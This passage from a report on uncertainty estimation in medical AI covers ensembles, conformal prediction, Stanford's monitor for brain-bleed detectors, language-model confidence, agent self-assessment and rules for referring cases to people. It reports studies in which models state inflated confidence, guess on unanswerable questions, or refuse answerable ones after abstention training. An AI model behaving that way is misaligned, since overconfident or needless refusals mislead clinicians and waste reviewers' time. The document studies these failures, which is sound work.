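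An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing as one model. Some developers reduce this by saving copies of one network at different points in a single training run, as *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) did with five copies. The less computing the copies take, though, the more alike they may be, and models that are too alike make the same mistakes. In *The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026), a competition to outline damaged heart muscle on scans, a team that used temperature scaling clearly beat the teams that used ensembles. The organisers attribute this to most teams having trained similar networks on the same small dataset, so the models in each ensemble hardly disagreed. Much of the uncertainty also came from the tissue's blurred edges, which are blurred for every model.

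An ensemble can improve the ranking of errors while making calibration worse. Albzour and Lam found this on 917 cervical cell images when they compared the averaged outputs of two networks with the better network alone.

| | Better single network | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Most confident cases before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
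| Abnormal cells called normal | 10 | 14 |

The figures in the third row are less reliable than they look, because each depends on a single image. The single network made one error at about the 168th most confident image, and without that image its figure might have been much higher. The area under the curve is better evidence because it uses all the images, and it was lower for the ensemble in all five rounds of testing. Nearly three-quarters of the cells were abnormal, but most slides in a real screening programme are normal, so the figures would not apply directly to a clinic. The ensemble missed more abnormal cells than the single network when it had to decide every case, and its advantage would appear only if a person reviewed the doubtful ones.

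### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible answers instead of a single one, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the list contains the correct answer. For example, a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic damage as none, mild, moderate or severe could return both mild and moderate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version, called split conformal prediction.

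1. Take n labelled photographs that the model did not see in training, say n = 99.
2. Give each one a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Choose the error rate a that you will tolerate, say 0.1, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Find the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so it is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.70.
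4. For a new photograph, score every possible grade in the same way and keep each one that scores 0.70 or less. These are the grades to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives 55% to "moderate", 35% to "severe", 8% to "mild" and 2% to "none", the list is "moderate or severe". If it gives 96% to "none", the list contains only "none".

The list is guaranteed to contain the correct grade at least 90% of the time. This follows from ranking 100 scores: the 99 old ones and the score of the new photograph's true grade. If the new photograph is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model gets the same guarantee, but its lists will be so long that they are useless. Temperature scaling also preserves the guarantee. *LATA* (2026), which tests conformal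 methods on medical images, finds that changing the temperature alters the length of the lists but not how often they contain the correct answer, provided that the old and new cases are processed in the same way.

This argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. The assumption fails if the new patients are older, or if the clinic has bought another camera. It can also fail in less obvious ways. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, estimated blood pressure from pulse sensors and used a conformal method to set ranges that should have contained the true systolic pressure 68% of the time. With one network, the ranges met that target when the same patients appeared in the calibration and test data, but contained the true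 pressure only 59% of the time for new patients. The calibration data for the test on new patients had 16,200 recordings from only 45 people.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With one particular set of 99 photographs, the true figure will usually be between 83% and 95%. With a set of 1,000, it will usually be within about two points of 90%.

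The guarantee covers all cases together, but an operator could easily misread it as an error rate for automatic decisions. Suppose a clinic accepts the model's grade whenever the list has one entry and refers the rest. Of 1,000 photographs, 600 get a single grade and 400 get several. The guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 lists to omit the correct grade. If those are all single-grade lists, only about 83% of the automatic decisions are right. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, so the clinic would have to measure the error rate of the single-grade cases separately.

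### Which method works best

The same study by Bench and colleagues compared eight methods on a second task, detecting atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) from 25-second recordings by a wrist sensor. The table gives some results for the two networks they tried. Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction than temperature scaling. It can raise some scores and lower others, as long as it doesn't reverse their order.

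| | ECE, smaller network | ECE, larger network | Fibrillation recognised, smaller network | Fibrillation recognised, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.122 | 0.098 | 67% | 64% |
| Ensemble | 0.076 | 0.074 | 54% | 61% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.081 | 0.075 | 54% | 61% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.062 | 0.050 | 37% | 46% |

The ensemble reduced the calibration error, and adding temperature scaling did not reduce it further. Isotonic regression gave the best calibration overall, but with it the smaller network recognised only 37% of the recordings with fibrillation. The correction had moved the scores of many such recordings below 50%, the cut-off for reporting fibrillation. It hardly changed the ranking of recordings, so a lower cut-off should recover most of the lost cases. But a buyer who compared only calibration errors would choose the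 version that misses the most patients.

The test data had about 15,400 recordings but at most 24 people, and only five people supplied all the recordings without fibrillation. Small differences between methods in this table may therefore reflect the particular people tested more than the methods. Bench and colleagues don't name a best method overall. They recommend that developers first decide how clinicians will use the score, and then test for that use, including separately for patients with and without the condition.

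The biosignals review recommends combining an ensemble with a later correction as the standard approach, and identifies no method that has consistently beaten it. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) also ranks ensembles among the strongest methods for calibration and for spotting unfamiliar cases. The combination seems a reasonable default, but the heart-scan competition and the pulse-sensor results are both exceptions to some part of this advice, so a hospital would still have to test the combination on its own patients.

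### Stanford's monitor for brain-bleed detection

Most of these methods need access to the model's probabilities, and an ordinary ensemble also requires training the model again. A hospital that buys a scan reader usually can't see the probabilities or retrain the model, because the vendor sells it as a closed product. A Stanford group designed the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) for this situation and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work for policymakers.

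The monitor consists of five submodels, which the group trained to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans. When the commercial product reads a scan, the submodels read it too, and the monitor calculates the percentage that agree with the product's answer, in steps of 20. It then displays advice to the radiologist to place more, about the same or less confidence in the answer than usual. The submodels have different designs, unlike the copies in an ordinary ensemble, which should make them less likely to make the same mistakes. Monitoring improved as the group increased the number of submodels from one to five, and the group recommends using four or five.

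The group tested the monitor on just over 2,900 scans, with one commercial product that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared and one open-source model. In more than half of the scans, the monitor raised confidence in the answer. When the product had reported a bleed, the alerts improved accuracy by up to 38% in relative terms, with false alarms (alerts on correct answers) in under 1% of cases, according to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*. For example, a 38% relative gain would raise the share of reported bleeds that are real from 60% to 83%. The reported gain seems to be calculated as if a radiologist who gets an alert then reads the scan correctly.

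When bleeds are rare, many positive results are false, like most of the referrals in the prescription example, so there is plenty of room for improvement. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey reports that the gain held at prevalences from 30%, typical of emergency departments, down to 5%, typical of outpatients.

Negative results differ because most are already right. Carey gives the accuracy of the product's "no bleed" results as 93% when 15% of patients have a bleed and 98% when 5% do. Suppose the monitor raises an alert on half of the wrong negatives and 3% of the right ones (both rates are invented). Among 1,000 negative results, it would produce 35 useful alerts and 28 needless ones at 15% prevalence, and 10 useful alerts and 29 needless ones at 5%.

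The Stanford group found the best balance for negative results at 30% prevalence, and concluded that at lower prevalence the needless reviews often outweighed the gain. That conclusion depends on how harmful one considers each kind of error. Three needless reviews may be worth doing to find one missed bleed, which can kill. But radiologists who get mostly false alerts may stop taking them seriously, including the useful ones.

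Stanford Medicine reports that the monitor failed to detect a wrong answer in 4% of cases. If that means 4% of all scans, the monitor missed errors on about 116 scans. How well it performed depends on how often the product was wrong. The monitor would have missed a fifth of the product's errors if the product was wrong on 20% of scans, and two-fifths if it was wrong on 10%.

Fang and colleagues say that these failures typically involved very faint bleeds, or features that look like a bleed but aren't one, and that radiologists find the same scans hard. Radiologists are therefore least likely to catch an error when the monitor has wrongly confirmed the product's answer. Different designs don't help much if the sign of a bleed is barely present in the image.

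The monitor's performance also differed by sex, age and race. The policy brief gives no figures for these gaps. It attributes them to groups being under-represented in the training data or differing between the training and test scans. A hospital whose patients differ from Stanford's would need to check the monitor as well as the product.

Each new use requires its own submodels and its own labelled scans. For brain bleeds, the number of scans needed is manageable. Carey reports that scans from about 4,600 people, a quarter of the training data, gave nearly the best performance, and that about 900 people were enough at 5% prevalence with smaller submodels. Fang and colleagues suggest that regulators consider requiring vendors to make such monitoring possible, perhaps under a professional body such as the American College of Radiology. Vendors already have the labelled scans to build monitors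 cheaply, but a monitor trained on the same scans as the product would probably have the same gaps.

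## How confidence is measured in language models and AI agents

An AI scan reader chooses from a fixed list of answers, but a language model writes free text. If a doctor asks which of a patient's drugs is causing her cough, the model might write "lisinopril", "probably the lisinopril" or "her ACE inhibitor" (lisinopril's drug class). All three answers refer to the same drug, but the model gives each wording its own probability. The doctor needs to know how likely the claim is to be true, which none of those probabilities measures.

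### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as it does for a scan reader's possible answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (*Semantic Energy*, 2025). If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36, even if both make the same claim. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing uncertainty about what to claim with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

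A high word probability can also mislead. After "The patient is allergic to", a model may give "penicillin" a high probability because the phrase is so common, whatever this patient's record contains. Looking only at the words that carry the claim helps. One method tested in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores a phrase by its most uncertain token, so that high confidence in filler words doesn't mask uncertainty about a drug name.

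In multiple-choice questions, wording hardly matters because the answer is a single letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-4's probabilities for the letters A to D with its accuracy. The two matched well after the first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text, and less well after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn high ratings. Most people use models that have been through both stages, and vendors often don't release the probabilities.

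### Stated confidence

An operator without access to word probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
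| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 50% |

GPT-5, the newest of the five, was the only one whose average confidence was close to its accuracy. The group also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure. But the questions themselves were the same and accuracy stayed about the same, so GPT-5's steady confidence seems right.

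A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its word probabilities. In a harder version of the test, Llama's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the probability of the letter it chose averaged 28%. An even split among the four letters would give each 25%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions. Some of these are practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The group used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Someone who guesses blindly among four options and admits to 25% confidence will score 0.1875 on average, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet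 access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest blind guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newer models. The Brier score also rewards getting the answer right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

Stated confidence seems to be improving in the larger models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge other text, their stated confidence fits their verdicts better than it did in older models.

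Most users never ask for a numerical confidence level and see only whether an answer contains a hedge such as "I think" or "might". *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such wording reveals. The study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once in full and once with a key detail removed. About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so an operator who sent only hedged answers for review would miss most of the errors. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer is more hedged than a random right one, counting ties as half, was 0.56, where 0.5 is pure chance.

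### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement in meaning instead of wording. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. The entropy of the clusters measures how much the answers disagree.

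Suppose a doctor's software asks ten times which drug is causing the cough. Seven answers name lisinopril in various wordings, two name amlodipine and one names metformin. The clusters have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, which multiplies each share by its own logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

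Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits, the maximum. Many papers use natural logarithms, which turn 1.16 bits into 0.80 nats. An operator could refer every question above some level, say 1 bit, to a person, and that would include this one.

If all ten answers name amlodipine and all are wrong, there is one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Ten correct answers would get the same score. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own distribution of answers. If a model has learned an outdated dose from thousands of web pages, it may repeat that dose every time, and asking it a hundred times wouldn't reveal the error.

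Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary. These are only a subset of false outputs, and some users of the method claim more for it than its developers do. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it as a safety gate for clinics because it detected errors better than word probabilities did in the original tests. That is a fair reason to prefer it to word probabilities, but clinics would also need another check, because semantic entropy misses every error that a model makes consistently.

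Sampling also has practical limits. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Comparing ten answers pairwise in both directions can take 90 checks, besides generating the answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) says this takes a lot of computation and proposes a statistical shortcut. Clustering errors can also hide disagreement. If the second model treats "40 mg" and "40 mg twice a day" as equivalent, the score misses a dangerous difference.

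### Classifiers trained on internal states

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate how uncertain the model is. To build one, developers run the model on many questions, record the hidden states, and label each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* uses the semantic entropy from repeated sampling as the label. Training gives each number in the hidden state a weight so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The trained probe can then estimate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, without generating repeated answers, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains.

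This reduces the computation enough to score every answer, but a probe trained to predict semantic entropy will probably also miss consistent errors, because those had low entropy in the training examples. Developers could instead train a probe on answers labeled right or wrong. It might detect signs of a consistent error, if the hidden state contains any, but it needs a large set of checked answers and may fail on questions unlike those in the set. A hospital that rents a closed model can't build either kind of probe and would have to rely on the vendor.

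### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both stages of training. In the first, the model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts in it, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

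A model could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever the chance is above zero. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

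Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a target of 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for a target of 0.9.

*Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The arithmetic showing that these tests reward guessing is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in current models comes from them, since the people who rate responses during training may also prefer a confident answer to a refusal. OpenAI concedes in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that tests don't cause false answers directly.

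At least one prominent test now penalises guessing. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Only four of 40 models scored above zero in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro in the lead at 13 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, and in September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The company has revised the test at some point, so these scores may not be strictly comparable.

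A model can get a high score largely by knowing more rather than by declining more often. Artificial Analysis reports that in September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model must have been wrong on about 24% of the questions and declined only about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three times out of four. A penalty of one point corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, so even this test rewards an answer with a 51% chance of being right, which is far below any threshold a hospital would choose.

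A low rate of guessing isn't enough either. The very small model MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, giving wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it failed to get right, but it probably declines to answer nearly every question.

### Medical questions with something missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also replaced the correct option in each of their 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so all the other choices were wrong. GPT-4o chose the new option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%.

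GPT-5's stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86%, so GPT-5 gave more warning even though it looks worse here. An operator who referred every answer with a confidence of 80% or less would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. The operator would probably also have referred many of GPT-5's correct answers to ordinary questions, because its average confidence on those questions was barely above 80%.

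The replacement option was also a little misleading, because the questions contained enough information and lacked only the right answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used the option "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models in advance that such an option might be correct. On 200 MedMCQA questions, four newer models still chose a wrong answer 25–41% of the time, compared with 62–81% for the five models in the earlier test. The clearer instructions may explain some of this improvement.

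Afrasyab, a physician, ran two more tests. In one, he removed the description of the patient and added an answer option saying there wasn't enough information. In the other, he cut the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and had four AI models judge whether each reply was too definite. The table shows how often each model failed. The first two columns use 300 questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam, and the last column excludes each model's verdicts on its own replies.

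| Model | Right option removed | Patient description removed | Message cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 13% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.8 failed most often on the multiple-choice questions and least often in conversation, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was best when the right option was missing and worst in conversation. A good result on one kind of test evidently doesn't carry over to another. A company that wants a chatbot to notice when patients leave out information should therefore test it on conversations.

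The conversation figures depend heavily on which judge rates the replies. GPT-5.5 rated only 14% of its own replies as too definite. On a sample of 50 replies, the AI judges approved 66–84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The test was rough, because the automatic cut often fell mid-word, and Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 prompts behind this sample could still be answered. Even so, the clinicians' ratings suggest that the failure rates in the last column are too low.

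More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. But *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to decline questions that have no answer, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite it as evidence that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining them.

Developers can also train a model to decline questions, but it may then decline too often. In one example that *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) presents as a success, a model answered "I don't know" to a multiple-choice question about the colour indicator on vaccine vials, saying that the question lacked context, even though one of the options was correct. If every such refusal went to a nurse, she would spend much of her day on questions the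 model could have answered.

### Predicting success on a whole task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. If each of 20 independent steps has a 99% chance of going right, the chance that all of them go right is about 82% (0.99²⁰). With 100 steps, it falls to 37%. To complete all 20 steps correctly 95% of the time, an agent needs to get each one right about 99.7% of the time. If the agent's confidence in each of the 20 steps is 99%, a rule that refers steps below 95% to a person would refer none of them, and nearly one task in five would fail.

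The steps in a real task aren't independent. If failures cluster in a few difficult tasks, more tasks succeed than multiplying the steps' probabilities of success would suggest. An agent that checks its work can also repair some mistakes. An operator therefore can't work out how reliable a whole task is from the confidence in its steps, so it makes sense to ask for an estimate for the whole task.

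*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence estimates on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. After an agent finished a task, a second agent based on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
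| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The AUROC here is the chance that a random success got a higher estimate than a random failure. All three values are close to 0.5, so the estimates hardly separated successes from failures. Estimates made before work began did slightly better (0.53 to 0.64), although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

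Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, the ordinary reviewer thought an incorrect one-line change looked sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field. For Claude, the instruction raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which improved calibration but did not help identify the failures. A standard statistical correction improved calibration more, reducing GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Looking for bugs also cost more than twice as much per task.

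These models are no longer the newest, but a later one was also overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 that turned out to be unclear or already solved. For the remaining 87, the model's estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

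The method probably widened the gap, because a model that picks the problems with the highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. Research mathematics is also much harder than renewing a prescription. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. An operator could use such estimates to decide which tasks to check first, but would need its own record of successes and failures to know how often tasks rated at 75% succeed.

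### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent could stop partway through a task and ask for help, but only if it can tell when it is in trouble. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while its true success rate was 27%. But the estimates fell about as much in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed, and by three-quarters of the way the AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. If the agent had stopped whenever its estimate fell below some level, it would have been about as likely to interrupt a task that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail. Gemini's estimates became more informative as the work went on, reaching an AUROC of 0.64, but they still averaged 67%.

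Missing instructions may be a better reason to stop than a general loss of confidence, because an agent can in principle notice them before it starts. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, one question asked which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming him. The five models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time, and otherwise guessed. About 6% of the attempted answers mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The setup may have discouraged questions, since the instructions called for accurate, concise answers and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting.

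Their figures give a rough idea of when asking is worthwhile. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. Removing the detail turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 77 right answers, or 16% of cases. Asking first would therefore be worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about six times the harm of an extra question. A wrong answer to a trivia question may not do that much harm, but a wrong guess by an agent about to change a patient's dose could easily do a thousand times the harm of a short delay.

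## Deciding which cases go to a human

Whether a person should review a case depends on the estimated chance that the output is wrong, but also on how much harm an error would do, how much time and money a review would take, and how often the reviewer would get the same case wrong.

### The cost rule

Let e be the probability that the system's decision is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong. An automatic decision costs eL on average. A referral costs c + rL, because the operator pays for every review and also for the reviewer's errors. Referral is therefore cheaper when

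eL > c + rL, which is the same as e > c/L + r.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $10,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is never wrong. The operator should then refer every case with more than a 0.2% chance of error.

A score that is off by two percentage points is too inaccurate for this decision, because the error is ten times the 0.2% threshold. If the system estimates a 0.1% chance of error and the true chance is 2.1%, the operator saves a $20 review but takes on an expected loss of $210. An average calibration error of two points would still be good by current standards, since the median in the fetal ultrasound review was eight. The operator could instead count errors among the cases the system would decide alone, but by the 3/n rule it would need 1,500 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.2%.

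The threshold is higher when the reviewer makes mistakes. If she gets 1% of such cases wrong, it rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and cases between the two are better left to the system. The rule also treats c and r as fixed, but a reviewer with a long queue may become slower and less accurate.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned losses to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He developed the trade-off between errors and rejections further in 1970. In the notation of *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), his threshold depends on the extra loss from rejecting a case divided by the extra loss from getting it wrong, which is c/L if correct decisions carry no loss. Chow assigned the same loss to every rejection, so r is added to account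 for reviewers' mistakes.

Chow also assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, so another option is to train a system to judge just that.

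Separate thresholds also make sense when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose missing an illness costs $10,000, recalling a healthy person for more tests costs $500, and a human review costs $20 and is always right. The system should then clear people without review only if their chance of illness is below 0.2%, recall them without review only if it is above 96%, and send everyone else to a person.

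### How errors grow with automation

An operator can choose a threshold using a risk-coverage curve, which plots errors among automatic decisions against coverage. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) provide the figures for such a curve in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. They ran a commercial AI system on 122,969 old mammography examinations from Norway, in which radiologists, two per examination, had found 752 cancers. The system ranked the examinations by suspicion, and Larsen and colleagues counted how many of those cancers screening would have missed if the AI had cleared the least suspicious 50%, 70% or 90% and radiologists had read the rest. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

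| Share cleared by AI | Cancers missed | Missed per 10,000 cleared | Missed per 10,000 in the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 33 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 99 | 8.9 | 27 |

The cost rule applies to the last column, because the operator is deciding whether to automate the *next* group of cases. At a threshold of 0.2%, or 20 per 10,000, radiologists should read at least part of the group added by going from 70% to 90% of examinations cleared. That group has 27 missed cancers per 10,000 examinations, although the average across all cleared examinations is only 8.9. The same point follows from Chow's 1970 result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections (here, referrals) equals the rejection threshold, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. Each batch of referrals removes fewer errors than the one before.

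The Norwegian counts fit the rule well because they include only cancers that radiologists had found, so they measure how many *more* cancers the AI would miss than the radiologists did, which corresponds to e − r. They don't include the roughly 680 healthy women who would have been spared a recall if half the examinations had been cleared. The result also depends heavily on how bad a missed cancer is considered to be. If it counts as 5,000 times as bad as reading one examination, instead of 500 times, the threshold falls to 2 per 10,000, and even clearing the lowest half looks like too much unless the avoided recalls make up for it.

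### When the reviewer finds the same cases hard

Most referral systems estimate e for each case but treat r as the same for all of them, which can send the wrong cases to people. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of error on each of two scans, and radiologists are wrong 1% of the time on scans like the first and 8% of the time on scans like the second. With the same costs as before, an automatic decision costs $500 on average for either scan. Referral costs $120 for the first and $820 for the second, so only the first should go to a radiologist.

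Systems that learn to defer are designed to make this distinction. Developers train them on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and a human's decision. The system learns where it and people each tend to be wrong, and refers a case if the person seems likely to do better. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites Raghu and colleagues (2019) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples. The approach needs many human decisions on cases whose outcome later became known. It may also go out of date when the staff change, since a system trained on three senior radiologists' decisions has little information about a new one's.

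If the reviewer's chance of error is always half the system's, the threshold in the first example doubles to 0.4%. If the two chances are equal, referral is never worthwhile, however unsure the system is. They can easily be equal when the case itself is hard to judge, as with a faint shadow on a scan, and the reviewer has no information that the system lacks.

Some evidence from mammography suggests that AI and radiologists tend to find the same cases difficult. Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study, says in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was unsure about. Referring those examinations to radiologists still seems justified, because the AI found fewer of the cancers in them than the radiologists did at the same specificity, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography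 Accuracy*, a summary of the study.

In other fields, the reviewer may have no advantage over the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers models that predict whether a borrower will default or a prisoner will reoffend. The event hasn't happened yet, so a loan officer who takes over an uncertain case can't check the right answer either. Referral usually assumes that unaided human judgement is better in uncertain cases, and the paper argues that this assumption is frequently unwarranted.

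### A screening example

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The system decides 8,000 cases by itself. Twenty of these people are ill, and the system flags 16 of them but confidently clears the other four. Humans read the remaining 2,000 cases, which include 80 ill people, and miss eight of them, or 10%. In total, the programme misses 12 ill people. If humans had read all 10,000 cases with the same miss rate, they would have missed ten.

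The eight misses among the referred cases would have happened under either arrangement, assuming people read those cases equally well. The whole difference comes from the 20 ill people whom no human checked, because the system missed four of them and humans would have missed two.

| Ill people the system confidently clears | Ill people humans miss | Total missed | Compared with humans reading everything |
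|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 fewer |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | the same |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 2 more |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 8 more |

The staff can't tell from their own work which row applies, because they read the same 2,000 cases and miss the same eight people in each row. A random check of 10% of the automatic decisions wouldn't quickly show them either, because even if the system had wrongly cleared ten people, the check would have a 35% chance of including none of them.

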